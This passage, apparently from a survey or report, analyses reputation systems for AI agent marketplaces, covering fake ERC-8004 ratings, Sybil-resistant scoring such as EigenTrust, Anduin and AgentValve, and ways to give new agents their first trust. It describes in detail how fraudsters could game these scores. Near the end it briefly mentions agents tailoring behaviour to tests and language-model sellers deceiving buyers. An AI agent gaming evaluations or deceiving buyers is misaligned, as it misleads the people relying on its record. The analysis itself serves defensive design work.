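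The payment records are a reason for caution about treating every flagged rating as fake. On Base, 669 ratings cite the number of an x402 payment, and each number leads to a real transfer. Only 57 of all the ratings that claim proof of payment came from unflagged reviewers, so at least 612 flagged ratings cite a real payment. The reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied the numbers from the public ledger. But all except one of the 669 payments went into the escrow account of a single marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, and some of these reviewers could be real customers whose wallets were funded by that marketplace or an app connected to it.

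The method also misses some fakes. A fraudster can fund wallets through a smart contract, which the method ignores, or withdraw money separately from several exchanges.

The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence than their funding. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, 74% of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, and on their busiest day they posted one about every 14 seconds. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

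These ratings clearly came from software, but not all of them look like attempts to mislead buyers. The flagged ratings on BSC tended to lower agents' scores. On Base, 11,618 agents with flagged ratings had no link to a registration file, so a buyer would have no obvious way to hire them. Someone may simply have been generating activity, perhaps hoping for a reward for early users.

Deliberate promotion is more plausible on Ethereum, where 81% of the rated agents that declared a service had flagged ratings, compared with 9% of those with no file. Among agents with a service that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of about 16 points.

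The remaining ratings on Ethereum may still contain some information. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* studied Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that more active agents tended to have better reputations after statistical adjustment. This could mean that active agents do better work, or that operators who promote their agents also keep them busy.

### The designers' answer

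The ERC-8004 draft warns about Sybil attacks and says the standard's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format. The designers expected other people to build the reputation systems, including systems that rate the reviewers, and never presented the plain average as a reliable score.

This division of work lets buyers choose among several scoring services, as they can with Drake's registry, which keeps no scores. It also helps when fraudsters adapt, because a company can update its own filter more easily than a blockchain community can agree to change a shared contract.

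QuickNode has built a filter of this kind. It counts the different wallets that have rated an agent as well as the total ratings, and it gives less weight to wallets with little history. A fraudster can get around the history check by using each wallet for a while first. Of the 80 wallets on Base, 56 had made exactly eight transactions before they began rating agents.

Xiong and colleagues reply that services for rating reviewers do not exist yet, and that any filter has to work with the same ratings. As I see it, the difficulty is that filtering out fake ratings does not add real ones.

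Some developers want to replace opinions with financial records. On the standard's discussion page, *ERC-8004*, the builder of AgentBond complains that agents can create fake clients and review themselves. Under AgentBond, agents deposit money before taking a job and lose it if they fail. Their scores come from completed payments, disputes and lost deposits. An operator can still fake a good record by hiring its own agent, approving the work and getting most of the money back. The builder argues that such records can't be faked because every entry is a blockchain transaction, but the operator's payments to its own agent would also be real transactions.

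### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes for the next version of the standard. The last column of the table describes what a cheat could still do after each change.

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use one test of whether an agent is active, and give no reputation to agents that fail | Blank registrations | Publish a valid file for a fake agent |
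| Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create a standard tag for overall ratings | Mixed scales | Post false ratings on the correct scale |
| Use a median or a trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence | Extreme values and repeated ratings | Use many wallets |
| Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify | Reviews from people who were never customers | Pay its own agent |
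| Make influence more expensive when more is at stake | Ratings that cost a quarter of a cent | Win disputes over false ratings, or fake sales |
| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit each group's influence | Many wallets under one operator | Fund each wallet separately |

Several companies have already made similar changes in their own products. Nuwa, which modified the standard's software, limits ratings to between 0 and 100. Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Neither change helps buyers who read the registry directly.

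The changes depend on one another. A median, the middle rating when they are put in order, protects well against one extreme value. But if the agent with ten ratings of 80 receives 11 fake ratings of 100, its average rises to about 90.5, while its median rises to 100. Using a median without limiting the number of fake reviewers could therefore make a large attack more effective.

Tying ratings to payments deters fake ratings most when the cheat loses part of each payment. Otherwise an operator that buys from its own agent loses only the transaction fees. If a marketplace keeps 10% of each payment, every fake five-cent sale costs half a cent more. If ratings are also weighted by the amount paid, faking the weight of $1,000 in sales would cost at least $100. However, honest sellers would pay the same 10%, and agents that offer free services could not earn ratings. Scores built from networks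 of payments are meant to limit what agents can gain by paying each other.

A deposit that reviewers lose for false ratings would also make cheating more expensive, but it could be hard to judge whether an opinion about quality was false.

Limiting the influence of each group of reviewers has the same weakness as the method used to flag those groups, so customers of one exchange might have to share a single reviewer's influence. Clients of a custodian, a company that holds cryptocurrency for others, could also look like one reviewer. A developer on the discussion page explains that when a custodian signs both the payment and the rating, the record names the custodian's key, not the client's agent. Grouping by verified identity avoids both problems, but only if reviewers have credentials from an issuer the reader trusts.

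Xiong and colleagues did not build or test these six changes, and they leave the effects on new agents to later work. They sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments, but it still presents the changes as proposals. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentValve* cited the weaknesses the study found as a continuing risk of relying on these ratings.

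### Checking the work instead

The Validation Registry could give buyers better evidence than opinions, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on any of the three blockchains' main networks by May 2026. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that its blockchain had been added to the standard's official software collection in June. The announcement lists the identity and reputation contracts but no validation contract.

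Developers have tried the idea on test networks, where the money has no value. On the discussion page, AgentChain's builders describe a system for checking large computations. A worker deposits money and submits a result, which others normally have 24 hours to challenge. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations first differ. For a job with four billion steps, they need about 11 rounds to reach a single step, which a smart contract can check. The loser forfeits its deposit.

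Another post on *ERC-8004* proposes that each validation record whom the agent acts for, which code it ran and what it had permission to do. A buyer could then tell whether a check applied to the agent's current version or to one the operator has since replaced.

Neither proposal would catch the seller that fills its database with invented waiting times, because rerunning its program would produce the same false answer. A 24-hour wait would also make little sense for a five-cent query, though it might be reasonable for a computation worth thousands of dollars.

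## Scoring methods that limit what fake identities can gain

ERC-8004's plain average gives a fake reviewer's rating as much weight as a real customer's. A scoring method can weight each rating by how much others trust the reviewer, but a fraudster's identities can trust one another. The method therefore has to measure trust starting from someone the fraudster does not control.

### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted members

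In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tackled this problem for file-sharing networks, where some members answered searches with fake or broken files. EigenTrust gives each member one public score:

1. Each member counts its good downloads from every other member and subtracts the bad ones. Suppose one member's results are 6 for Ana, 2 for Carl and −3 for Dan.
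2. It treats negative results as zero and divides the rest by their total. Ana gets 75% of this member's trust, Carl gets 25% and Dan gets none.
3. A member's public score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the member who gave it.

The second step prevents a fraudster from awarding a friend a million points, but it also makes Dan, who sent bad files, look the same as a stranger. In the third step, every score depends on other scores, so the network repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. In a simulation with 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

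The result equals the share of time a random walker would spend with each member if it kept moving from member to member in proportion to their trust. A group of fraudsters who trust only one another would trap this walker. Kamvar and colleagues therefore give it a fixed chance, *a*, of jumping at each step to one of a few pre-trusted members:

*new score = (1 − a) × trust received from others + a × share of the jumps*

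In EigenTrust, only pre-trusted members receive jumps, so a group that nobody outside trusts scores zero, however many identities it has. In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of members belonged to a malicious group.

The method fails if a pre-trusted member is working with the fraudsters. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers. In an open market for agents, whoever chose them would have a lot of power over which sellers get business.

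Fake identities also remain useful to anyone who has earned some outside trust. Suppose *a* is 10%. If two identities trust only each other, a walker that reaches them stays for ten steps on average, whereas an honest seller passes it on after one. The pair can collect about ten times the score of an honest seller with the same outside trust. A higher *a* reduces this advantage, but the scores then reflect little more than the pre-trusted members' opinions. *MeritRank* (2022) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and resistance to Sybil attacks in a related method.

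In 2007, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues reported that EigenTrust also performed poorly when two kinds of malicious members worked together. For example, one kind could share good files to earn trust and then pass that trust to the other.

### Why the score needs a starting point

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can fully resist Sybil attacks, although some asymmetric ones can, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of who trusts whom, so if two agents swapped all their links, they would also swap scores.

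An attacker can copy the whole market by creating one fake identity for every real agent and making the fakes rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The best-rated real agent then has a copy with the same pattern of links. A symmetric function has to give both the same score, so one of the attacker's fakes ties for first place.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) states that no symmetric function keeps rankings safe, even when an attacker is limited to one extra identity. These lecture notes are based partly on *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011).

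EigenTrust's list of pre-trusted members breaks the symmetry, because copies of those members would not be on the list. A personalised score breaks it by starting from the sellers that the importer's agent already trusts, so a fake importer that trusts fake sellers has no effect on the scores the agent sees. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, considers full personalisation necessary to resist Sybil attacks. With personalised scores, two buyers may see different scores for the same seller, and a buyer that trusts nobody yet sees no scores.

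### Maximum flow and the narrow link

Maximum flow is one way to calculate a personalised score. It treats each trust relationship as a pipe with a limited capacity and measures how much could flow from the reader to a seller through all the pipes at once.

The example below extends one by Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve. Ana and Carl are honest, while Boris is a fraudster with four fake agents.

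| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Importer to Ana | 30 |
| Importer to Carl | 15 |
| Ana to Boris | 10 |
| Carl to Boris | 10 |
| Boris to each fake agent | 1,000 |

The importer can send 10 to Boris through Ana and 10 through Carl, so Boris scores 20. Each fake agent also scores 20, because the wide pipes behind Boris can carry only the 20 that reaches him.

A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the reader from the seller. The two links into Boris form a cut with a total capacity of 20, so at most 20 can flow from the importer to him. The importer's own two links form another cut, with a capacity of 45. The maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Boris can add a million identities and give them links of any size, but the smallest cut stays at 20 unless honest agents decide to trust him more.

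A seller can still use a fake identity to push a rival down. Suppose the importer trusts Paula with 5 and Quinn with 1, and Paula trusts Quinn with 5. Quinn scores 6 and Paula scores 5. If Paula drops her link to Quinn and recreates it from a second identity that nobody trusts, Quinn's score falls to 1 and Paula comes first. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as safe from changes of rank. Loiseau disagrees, and this example supports him.

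Loiseau's notes list another method that passes this test, PathRank. It ranks each agent by the length of the shortest route from the reader, counting strong trust as a short distance. Anyone on the shortest route to a rival is closer to the reader than the rival is, and so already ranks higher. But PathRank uses only the shortest route, so ten independent recommendations may count for no more than one.

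Maximum flow also does not limit the total a group can collect. If the importer treated each score as a spending limit in dollars, it could pay $20 to each of Boris's four fake agents and lose $80. With 10,000 fake agents, it could lose $200,000. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the attacker's identities, and by that measure maximum flow is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

### Anduin's network of payments

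Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate scores from payments instead of ratings in *Anduin*. Several of them work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. They argue that voluntary ratings are too rare, citing fewer than 4,000 for ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,000 across three blockchains, but very few came with evidence of a purchase, so the argument for using payments still holds.

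Suppose the importer's agent already buys weather forecasts, and a shipping company buys from the same forecaster and also pays the port data seller in Rotterdam. This creates a route from the importer through the forecaster and the shipping company to the port data seller. Anduin rates only the sellers that a buyer can reach by such a route and has not yet paid. In the basic version, the capacity of each link is the amount the buyer paid the seller over the past 90 days.

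Simpler scores based on the same payments are easy to manipulate:

- If the score counts every payment to a seller, or every buyer that has paid it, a fraudster can pay itself from many wallets.
- If it counts only buyers who share a seller with the importer, each fake buyer can make a tiny payment to the forecaster and another to the fraudster.
- If it adds up what those shared buyers spend, one fake buyer can make a tiny payment to the forecaster and a huge one to the fraudster.

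Anduin has three ratings that limit what fake identities can gain. To compare them, suppose the importer has paid the forecaster $4, the shipping company has paid the forecaster and the port data seller $8 each, and a freight broker has paid those two sellers $1 each.

| Rating | How it uses the importer's $4 link | Port data seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | The shipping company and the broker share it | 4 |
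| Sum | Each has a separate $4 limit, so they add 4 and 1 | 5 |
| Amplified | They pool two $4 limits, and the shipping company can use all $8 | 8 |

The flow rating is an ordinary maximum flow. It often gives good candidates the same score, because several of them reach the limit set by the importer's own spending. In the tests, 78% of buyers had more than one seller tied for first place. The other two ratings avoid many ties by giving more credit when several buyers chose the same seller.

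### Why a fraudster has to spend real money

Ramji and colleagues prove that none of the three ratings can exceed what a fraudster pays to sellers the importer already uses. The argument runs as follows:

1. The fraudster's agent has no honest customers, so every route to it passes through one of the fraudster's fake buyers.
2. A fake buyer is on a route only if it has paid a seller that the importer uses.
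3. The fraudster does not own that seller, so it cannot get the payment back.
4. These payments form a cut between the importer and the fraudster's agent, so the score cannot exceed their total.

The amplified rating enlarges only the links from the importer to its known sellers. The cut lies beyond those links, so the limit still applies. Even with 10,000 wallets, a fraudster would have to pay the forecaster more than $8 to beat the port data seller's score of 8.

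A fraudster can still use fake identities to raise the forecaster's score by the full amount it spends. With the sum rating, a single fake buyer that pays the forecaster $8 adds only 4 to the score, because the importer's link is worth $4, but two fake buyers that pay $4 each add 8.

The proof counts the money as lost, but the fraudster receives weather forecasts in return. If it needs them anyway or can resell them, the attack costs less. The payment records are also public, so the fraudster can look up which sellers the importer uses before spending anything.

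### How well Anduin predicts, and what an attack costs

The researchers collected 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. To test the ratings, they used the 90 days up to 21 June and checked whether each rating could predict the next new seller a buyer would pay.

Most buyers could not be part of this test. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, and 813 of those paid a new seller that already had at least two customers. The 813 had an average of about 381 candidates each, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

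The table also shows the estimated cost of getting a fake seller into first place, or into the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's actual choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all payments | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Add up shared buyers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Count shared buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
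| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating was about as accurate as counting shared buyers, with a difference of about three of the 813 buyers, but attacking it cost 23 times as much. Counting all payments makes first place even harder to fake, because reaching it would take 12.8 million fake payments, but a top-25 place would cost a fraudster only $310.

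The $8,259 is about 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, or roughly $10 per buyer. The protection is much weaker for the largest buyer, which spent $12,612. A fraudster could take first place in that buyer's list for $291. If the ranking then brought the fraudster 3% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days, the fraudster would receive $378 and make a profit.

Payment size was a fairly poor measure of a relationship because one large purchase can outweigh months of regular use. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer paid a seller instead of the dollars paid, the amplified rating picked the right seller for 25.5% of buyers. A fraudster could build a link with tiny payments, but a link worth 30 would take 30 days. The researchers left this version out of their main cost estimates because they could not assign a dollar cost to the wait.

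### What if a known seller is dishonest?

The proof assumes that the fraudster owns none of the sellers the importer already uses. A fraudster could break this assumption by selling the importer something genuine first.

Suppose the fraudster also runs a real weather service, and the importer once paid that service five cents. The fraudster creates 200 fake buyers, and each makes one payment to the weather service and another to the fraudster's port data agent. None of this money leaves the fraudster's control. With the sum or amplified rating, each fake buyer can add five cents to the port data agent's score, for a total of $10, which would put the agent ahead of the honest seller that scored 8. The 400 payments would cost about $6.80 at the average fee used in the paper, and less on a blockchain with lower fees.

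The flow rating would stop at five cents, because all 200 fake buyers have to share the importer's one small link. It therefore holds up best against a dishonest known seller, but it predicts poorly. The other two ratings predict well but can fail after a single five-cent purchase.

An honest-looking forecaster could also sell its influence. It might accept the fraudster's $8 on the blockchain and privately return $7, while the ledger would still show a payment of $8. A buyer could reduce both risks by starting only from sellers it has checked carefully, but it would then have fewer routes and candidates.

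The bound does not cover a seller that earns its reputation either. When honest buyers pay the fraudster's agent for real work, their payments raise its score at no cost to the fraudster, who can later exploit that reputation.

### Does a payment mean the work was good?

A payment shows that a buyer chose a seller, but the buyer may have regretted it. In Anduin's data, 51% of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers may have needed only one answer, while others may have received bad data and never returned. A dissatisfied buyer's payment still raises the seller's score as much as a satisfied buyer's.

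The accuracy test measures which seller a buyer paid next, not whether the work was good, so it does not settle this question. If many buyers find sellers through the same directory, a rating could predict their choices well even if the directory recommends poor sellers. Giving more weight to repeat purchases would probably help with five-cent queries. It would help less with port data, since an importer may buy invented waiting times for weeks before a late ship reveals the problem.

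### AgentValve reserves trust for each payment

Zhang and colleagues use complaints as well as payments. AgentValve uses the amount of unused trust connecting a buyer to a seller to allow or block a payment, rather than to rank sellers.

Suppose the capacities in the example with Boris are in dollars, and the importer wants to pay $20 to one of his fake agents:

1. A program outside the blockchain finds a route that carries $10 through Ana and $10 through Carl.
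2. A smart contract checks the route. In a single step, it sends the money to the seller and reserves that capacity on every link along the route.
3. If the importer reports good work, the contract frees the capacity and adds a direct link worth $20 from the importer to the seller. A neutral report only frees the capacity.
4. If the importer complains, the contract permanently removes the reserved capacity.

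A complaint therefore reduces both the importer's trust in Ana and Carl and their trust in Boris. If the importer reports nothing before a deadline, the contract treats that as a neutral report.

While the $20 is reserved, the other three fake agents cannot receive anything, because both links into Boris are full. Ordinary maximum flow would have given each of them a score of 20. With AgentValve, all honest agents together can have at most $20 at risk with Boris's group at any moment. This follows from the cut, because every payment to the group has to reserve at least its own value on the links into Boris, and the contract never lets two payments use the same capacity.

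*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposed a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. A limit on the total damage from all malicious users is more useful in a market where identities are free, because a fraudster can always create another identity.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the amount at risk did not change. Two simpler rules, which set spending limits from the number or value of positive reports, put 10,000 times as much at risk. The test shows that AgentValve's software behaves as the proof predicts. But because the researchers fixed the capacity of the links into the fraudulent group in advance, the test does not show how easily a real fraudster could persuade honest agents to increase it.

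The limit also caps only how much can be taken at one time, not the total over time. Suppose the deadline for reports is one week, but the importer takes two weeks to discover that the waiting times were invented. The contract frees the $20 after the first week, and Boris can take another $20 before anyone complains. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice fraud but would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer. A seller can also increase the capacity of its links through good work. $500 of well-reviewed sales gives it up to $500 of extra capacity, which it can then use to cheat.

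AgentValve costs too much for very small purchases on Ethereum. Even a payment over a single direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents, and a report adds roughly 1 to 7 cents. A buyer would not pay that for a five-cent query, although the fee would matter little for a $50 order.

### How much damage can false complaints do?

Because complaints destroy capacity, a malicious buyer could use them to cut honest agents off from one another. AgentValve limits this by linking the buyer to an honest agent only after the buyer has paid that agent and given it a good report. It also limits the number of links in each path.

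Suppose the limit is six links. A saboteur pays an honest seller $100 and reports good work, which gives it a $100 link to that seller. It then pays $100 to its own second identity, along a path through five honest agents, and complains. The complaint destroys $100 on each of the four links between those agents, or $400 in total. The second payment goes back to the saboteur, so the attack costs it the original $100, which also bought it a service.

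The paper's main theorem gives a slightly looser limit. With a limit of six links, false complaints can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents for every dollar saboteurs have paid honest agents. In tests on real Ethereum data with a limit of eight links, they destroyed an average of 3.6 dollars per dollar paid, about half the theoretical maximum of seven.

These figures are gross payments. If the honest seller later refunds the $100, the saboteur keeps the link and the attack costs almost nothing. A saboteur can also block honest trade without complaining, by repeatedly making a payment and letting the capacity stay reserved until the deadline. Shorter paths would reduce the capacity each of these payments ties up.

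### Too few links

Both systems need a market in which honest agents have many connections. Older defences that search social networks for fake accounts rely on a similar assumption, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat some of these defences.

Anduin works better with more payment history. When it used 90 days of payments, 91% of the 813 test buyers had their next seller somewhere on their list of candidates, compared with 71% when it used 15 days. These buyers were unusually active, so the lists would probably be worse for the many buyers that made a few payments and stopped.

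The evidence for AgentValve is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues built a network from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum from 29 January to 2 August 2026. Although they treated every past payment as if the buyer had been satisfied, the network had only 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and just 1.8% of possible pairs of buyers and sellers had any route between them.

The researchers then tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between pairs that did have a route. Under any rules, 44 would fail because the links were too small. When each payment could use only one path of at most two links, 13 went through, compared with 50 when it could use up to eight paths of up to ten links. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, every payment went through under the looser limits, so a larger and denser market could solve much of this problem.

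Until then, a few links matter far more than the rest. In a separate test that gave every link the same capacity, removing the five most central links disconnected 30% of the pairs that had a route, compared with less than 1% when five links were removed at random. AgentValve limits how many dollars of trust a saboteur can destroy, but not which links the saboteur attacks. A saboteur who could route payments through those five links could cut off a large part of the market with a small budget.

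## How a new agent can earn its first trust

The third port data seller in the importer's search has no ratings, so the importer's agent cannot tell whether the seller is an honest newcomer or a cheat with a new identifier. Designers call this the cold-start problem. It can also affect agents that have ratings, because a careful buyer who ignored the reviewers that Xiong and colleagues flagged would have to treat most of the rated agents on BSC and Base as new.

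Scoring methods that resist fake identities make it harder for new agents to get started, because they only pass on trust that already exists. Anduin, for example, has no route to a seller until someone has paid it, and a buyer that has never made a payment has no routes at all. A new buyer could start from a directory of vetted sellers, but Ramji and colleagues point out that human reviewers cannot keep up as the number of services grows.

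Someone has to be the first to deal with a new agent. The agent can give them a reason to by behaving well, or it can rely on something a cheat would find hard to replace, such as money, a sponsor, a security chip or a well-known operator.

### The starting score

An agent gains nothing by replacing a damaged identity with a new one that ranks even lower. An older system called Sporas therefore starts everyone at the lowest possible score, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. That paper specifies MagMell, an as yet unbuilt network for publishing research, and tests parts of it in simulations with artificial accounts.

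MagMell would start a new account at about the 27th percentile. In the simulations, 23% of honest members ranked below a new account, so they would have gained by abandoning their records and starting over. Starting newcomers at the median would tempt about half of the honest members to do this. A lower start would tempt fewer but hold back every honest newcomer.

### Probation with small jobs

MagMell puts new accounts on probation for 26 weeks, during which they cannot vouch for anyone and can stake only a little of their reputation on a review. A marketplace for agents could similarly cap the size of each job a new agent takes and raise the cap as the agent completes more jobs.

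A dishonest seller can wait for the cap to rise before it steals. Suppose established sellers charge $1 for a short port report that costs them 60 cents to produce. A newcomer has to charge 70 cents to attract buyers for its first 20 reports, so it earns 10 cents on each instead of 40. It delivers those 20 reports honestly. The importer then prepays $50 for a survey of Brazil's coffee ports, and the seller keeps the money and returns under a new name. Selling another 20 reports at the lower price costs it 20 × 30 cents, or $6, so the theft leaves it $44 better off.

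To remove that profit, the marketplace has to keep the largest prepayment at or below the cost of starting again:

*limit = cost of a new identity + 30 cents × small jobs completed at the newcomer's price*

| Small jobs completed | Limit if identities are free | Limit if each identity needs a $55 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $55 |
| 20 | $6 | $61 |
| 100 | $30 | $85 |
| 167 | $50 | $105 |

The limit can rise only while the seller works at the newcomer's price. If buyers pay the full price after 20 jobs, the limit has to stay at $6, because a seller that starts over under a new identity has to repeat at most 20 jobs at the newcomer's price. So where identities are free, an honest newcomer must give up about $50 of income before a buyer can safely prepay it $50.

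This rule is too strict if large orders arrive regularly. Suppose one $50 order arrives for every 20 small jobs and earns an honest seller $10 in profit. A seller that starts again also misses those orders, which adds 50 cents to the cost of each job it has to repeat. A $50 limit is then safe after about 63 jobs.

The rule is too lenient to deter a seller that plans to leave the market, because that seller will never have to rebuild its record. It keeps the $50 and the $2 it earned on the small reports. To be deterred, it would have to lose $50 in total on the 20 small jobs, or $2.50 each, and few honest newcomers would accept that loss. A fraudster can also buy its own reports, so the discount only shifts money between its own wallets and probation costs it only transaction fees.

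Small jobs can also be the wrong kind of evidence. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines a scoring rule in which success at one skill counts, at a reduced weight, toward another:

*score for the hard skill = (weight × easy jobs × easy score + hard jobs × hard score) ÷ (weight × easy jobs + hard jobs)*

If an agent has never done a hard job, the weight and number of its easy jobs cancel out, so its score for the hard skill equals its score on easy jobs. One perfect easy job is therefore enough to give it a perfect score for the hard skill, and capping the number of easy jobs that count does not prevent this. In one test, an agent used its record with a note-taking app to win tasks in a phone app it had no record with.

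Starting from a poor score would fix this. If the calculation began with five imaginary jobs and a 25% success rate, a perfect result on one easy job, counted as a tenth of a job, would raise the score only to about 26%. MagMell similarly mixes each account's early results with a low starting estimate.

### Paying to enter

AgentValve sells newcomers their first trust. Zhang and colleagues assume that a few honest agents, called trust roots, exist from the start, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted members. A new seller joins as follows:

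1. It registers and chooses a trust root.
2. It pays a fee that it can never recover, say $20.
3. If the trust root has enough left in a budget set in advance, the smart contract creates a $20 link from the root to the seller. Nobody has to approve the seller.
4. Buyers can send payments over that link, and each good report adds a direct link from the buyer worth the amount paid.

A new buyer with no links of its own can also make its first payment through a trust root. On top of the fee, the seller's registration and first link cost 6 to 28 cents in Ethereum transaction fees at the paper's prices.

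A fraudster that pays the $20 fee and immediately steals $20 gains nothing. If it first sells 20 honest reports at 70 cents each, good reviews can add $14 of links, and it can then steal as much as $34. Starting again would cost it $26, which is the $20 fee plus the $6 it loses by selling cheaply, so it can come out $8 ahead. The links grow by 70 cents per report, but the rule for probation allows only 30 cents.

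Because newcomers buy this trust, the fee deters the poor more than the rich, a drawback that Friedman and Resnick identified. A seller that makes two cents on each five-cent query needs 1,000 sales to earn back $20. For this reason, MagMell charges no entry fee. A wealthy fraudster could also use up the trust roots' budgets, leaving later newcomers with no way to buy a link.

### A sponsor with something to lose

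In MagMell, a full member can vouch for a newcomer by locking up part of its own reputation for 52 weeks. If the newcomer turns out to be a fake identity or colludes with others during that time, the system destroys the locked reputation. Each member can vouch for at most five newcomers a year.

These limits slow an attacker but do not stop it. Suppose one dishonest member vouches for five fake accounts. They finish probation after 26 weeks, and each vouches for five more. After a year the attacker has 30 fake full members, provided nobody catches any of them and each earns enough reputation to lock up. A sponsor could also sell its support. If vouching for a cheat would cost the sponsor $50 in lost business, a fraudster who expects to steal $300 can afford to pay the sponsor more than $50.

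*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes RepuLink, which gives a new agent a starting score based on its endorsements. The score is higher when the endorsers have better reputations, and an endorser that backs ten newcomers equally gives each a tenth of its influence. Later reviews of the newcomer, good or bad, raise or lower its endorsers' scores and, to a lesser extent, the scores of whoever endorsed them.

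The researchers tested the cold start on a network of trust links between members of Epinions, a consumer review site. They added three new members with 50 endorsers each. The first newcomer's endorsers were mainly members with high reputations, the second's average and the third's low. Their starting scores were high, moderate and low, in that order. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but the test covered only the starting scores, so it does not show that the scores predict behaviour.

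A second simulation followed seven members over 30 rounds. Two of them behaved equally well, each receiving good ratings about 60% of the time. One had endorsed a well-behaved member and finished with a score of about 0.87, while the other had endorsed a badly behaved one and finished at about 0.60. The gap gives members a reason to choose carefully whom they endorse. It also makes the score less useful to a buyer, who wants to know only how well the seller works.

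In further tests, rewarding good endorsements changed the rankings much more than penalizing bad ones. This could help a fraudster, who can use fake identities to praise a fake newcomer and so raise its endorser's score. Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to attacks for later work.

An account can also join MagMell without a sponsor if, over 26 weeks, it earns enough recognition from trusted members in at least two research communities. The closest market equivalent would be a seller that satisfies established buyers who have no connection to one another. This route depends more on the newcomer's own conduct than sponsorship does, but established members still have to notice the newcomer.

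### The operator's existing name

A company whose other agents have good records can sign a statement that it also runs the new one. Suppose its nine existing agents earn $500 a month in total, and buyers would avoid all nine for a month if the new one cheated. The new agent could then hold up to $500 in prepayments on its first day without making theft worthwhile.

The marketplace would have to apply that limit to all ten agents together. If each could hold $500, the company could steal $5,000 in one day and lose only $500 of future income. The buyer also needs an issuer to confirm that the company runs the agent.

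This costs an established operator almost nothing, but a new operator has no other business to put at risk. It also protects buyers only if they avoid the company's other agents after one cheats. A customer who depends on one of those agents may keep buying from it even after the tenth agent has cheated somebody else.

### Tests before entry

A marketplace could ask a new seller of port data 100 questions about past waiting times and compare its answers with harbour records. The seller needs no money, sponsor or previous customers if the marketplace pays for the test.

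*AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) warns that agents can tailor their behaviour to a test, and that competence at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another. Chishti would therefore keep separate records for different kinds of work. Because tests range from quick automated checks to expensive expert reviews, he would also record how thorough each one was. The paper leaves the question of how a new agent should build its first record to future research.

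Passing the test shows that the seller can find correct waiting times, but it may not do so when nobody is checking. A fraudster could use a strong model for the test and a cheaper one afterwards, or save the correct answers and reuse them to pass the test under 400 identities. Asking new questions each time would prevent the reuse of answers. Later tests disguised as ordinary orders would help with sellers that switch models.

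Checking also takes attention away from newcomers. In one MagMell simulation, readers spent 15% of their reading on criticised papers. This provided more evidence about whether the critics were right, but it cut the chance that readers would notice an average new paper from 51% to 30%.

### Escrow, deposits and insurance

With escrow, a new agent cannot keep a prepayment without delivering the work, because it receives no money in advance. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, an escrow standard proposed in February 2026. The buyer pays into a smart contract, the seller submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the contract pays the seller or refunds the buyer.

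With escrow, the buyer has to trust the evaluator instead of the seller. The seller has to trust the evaluator too, since a dishonest one could help a buyer get work for nothing. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of an evaluator's minimum fee, compared with a typical payment of one cent. A $1 fee rules out escrow for five-cent queries but adds only 2% to a $50 order. Escrow also does little against invented waiting times if the evaluator cannot check them before releasing the money.

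A newcomer can instead put up a deposit that it loses if a buyer proves its claims false. Lei and colleagues explain that such a deposit costs a truthful seller little and a lying one a lot, so it can distinguish the two before either has a record. They cite an earlier experiment with human buyers and language-model sellers, in which deposits reduced deception and raised honest sellers' profits.

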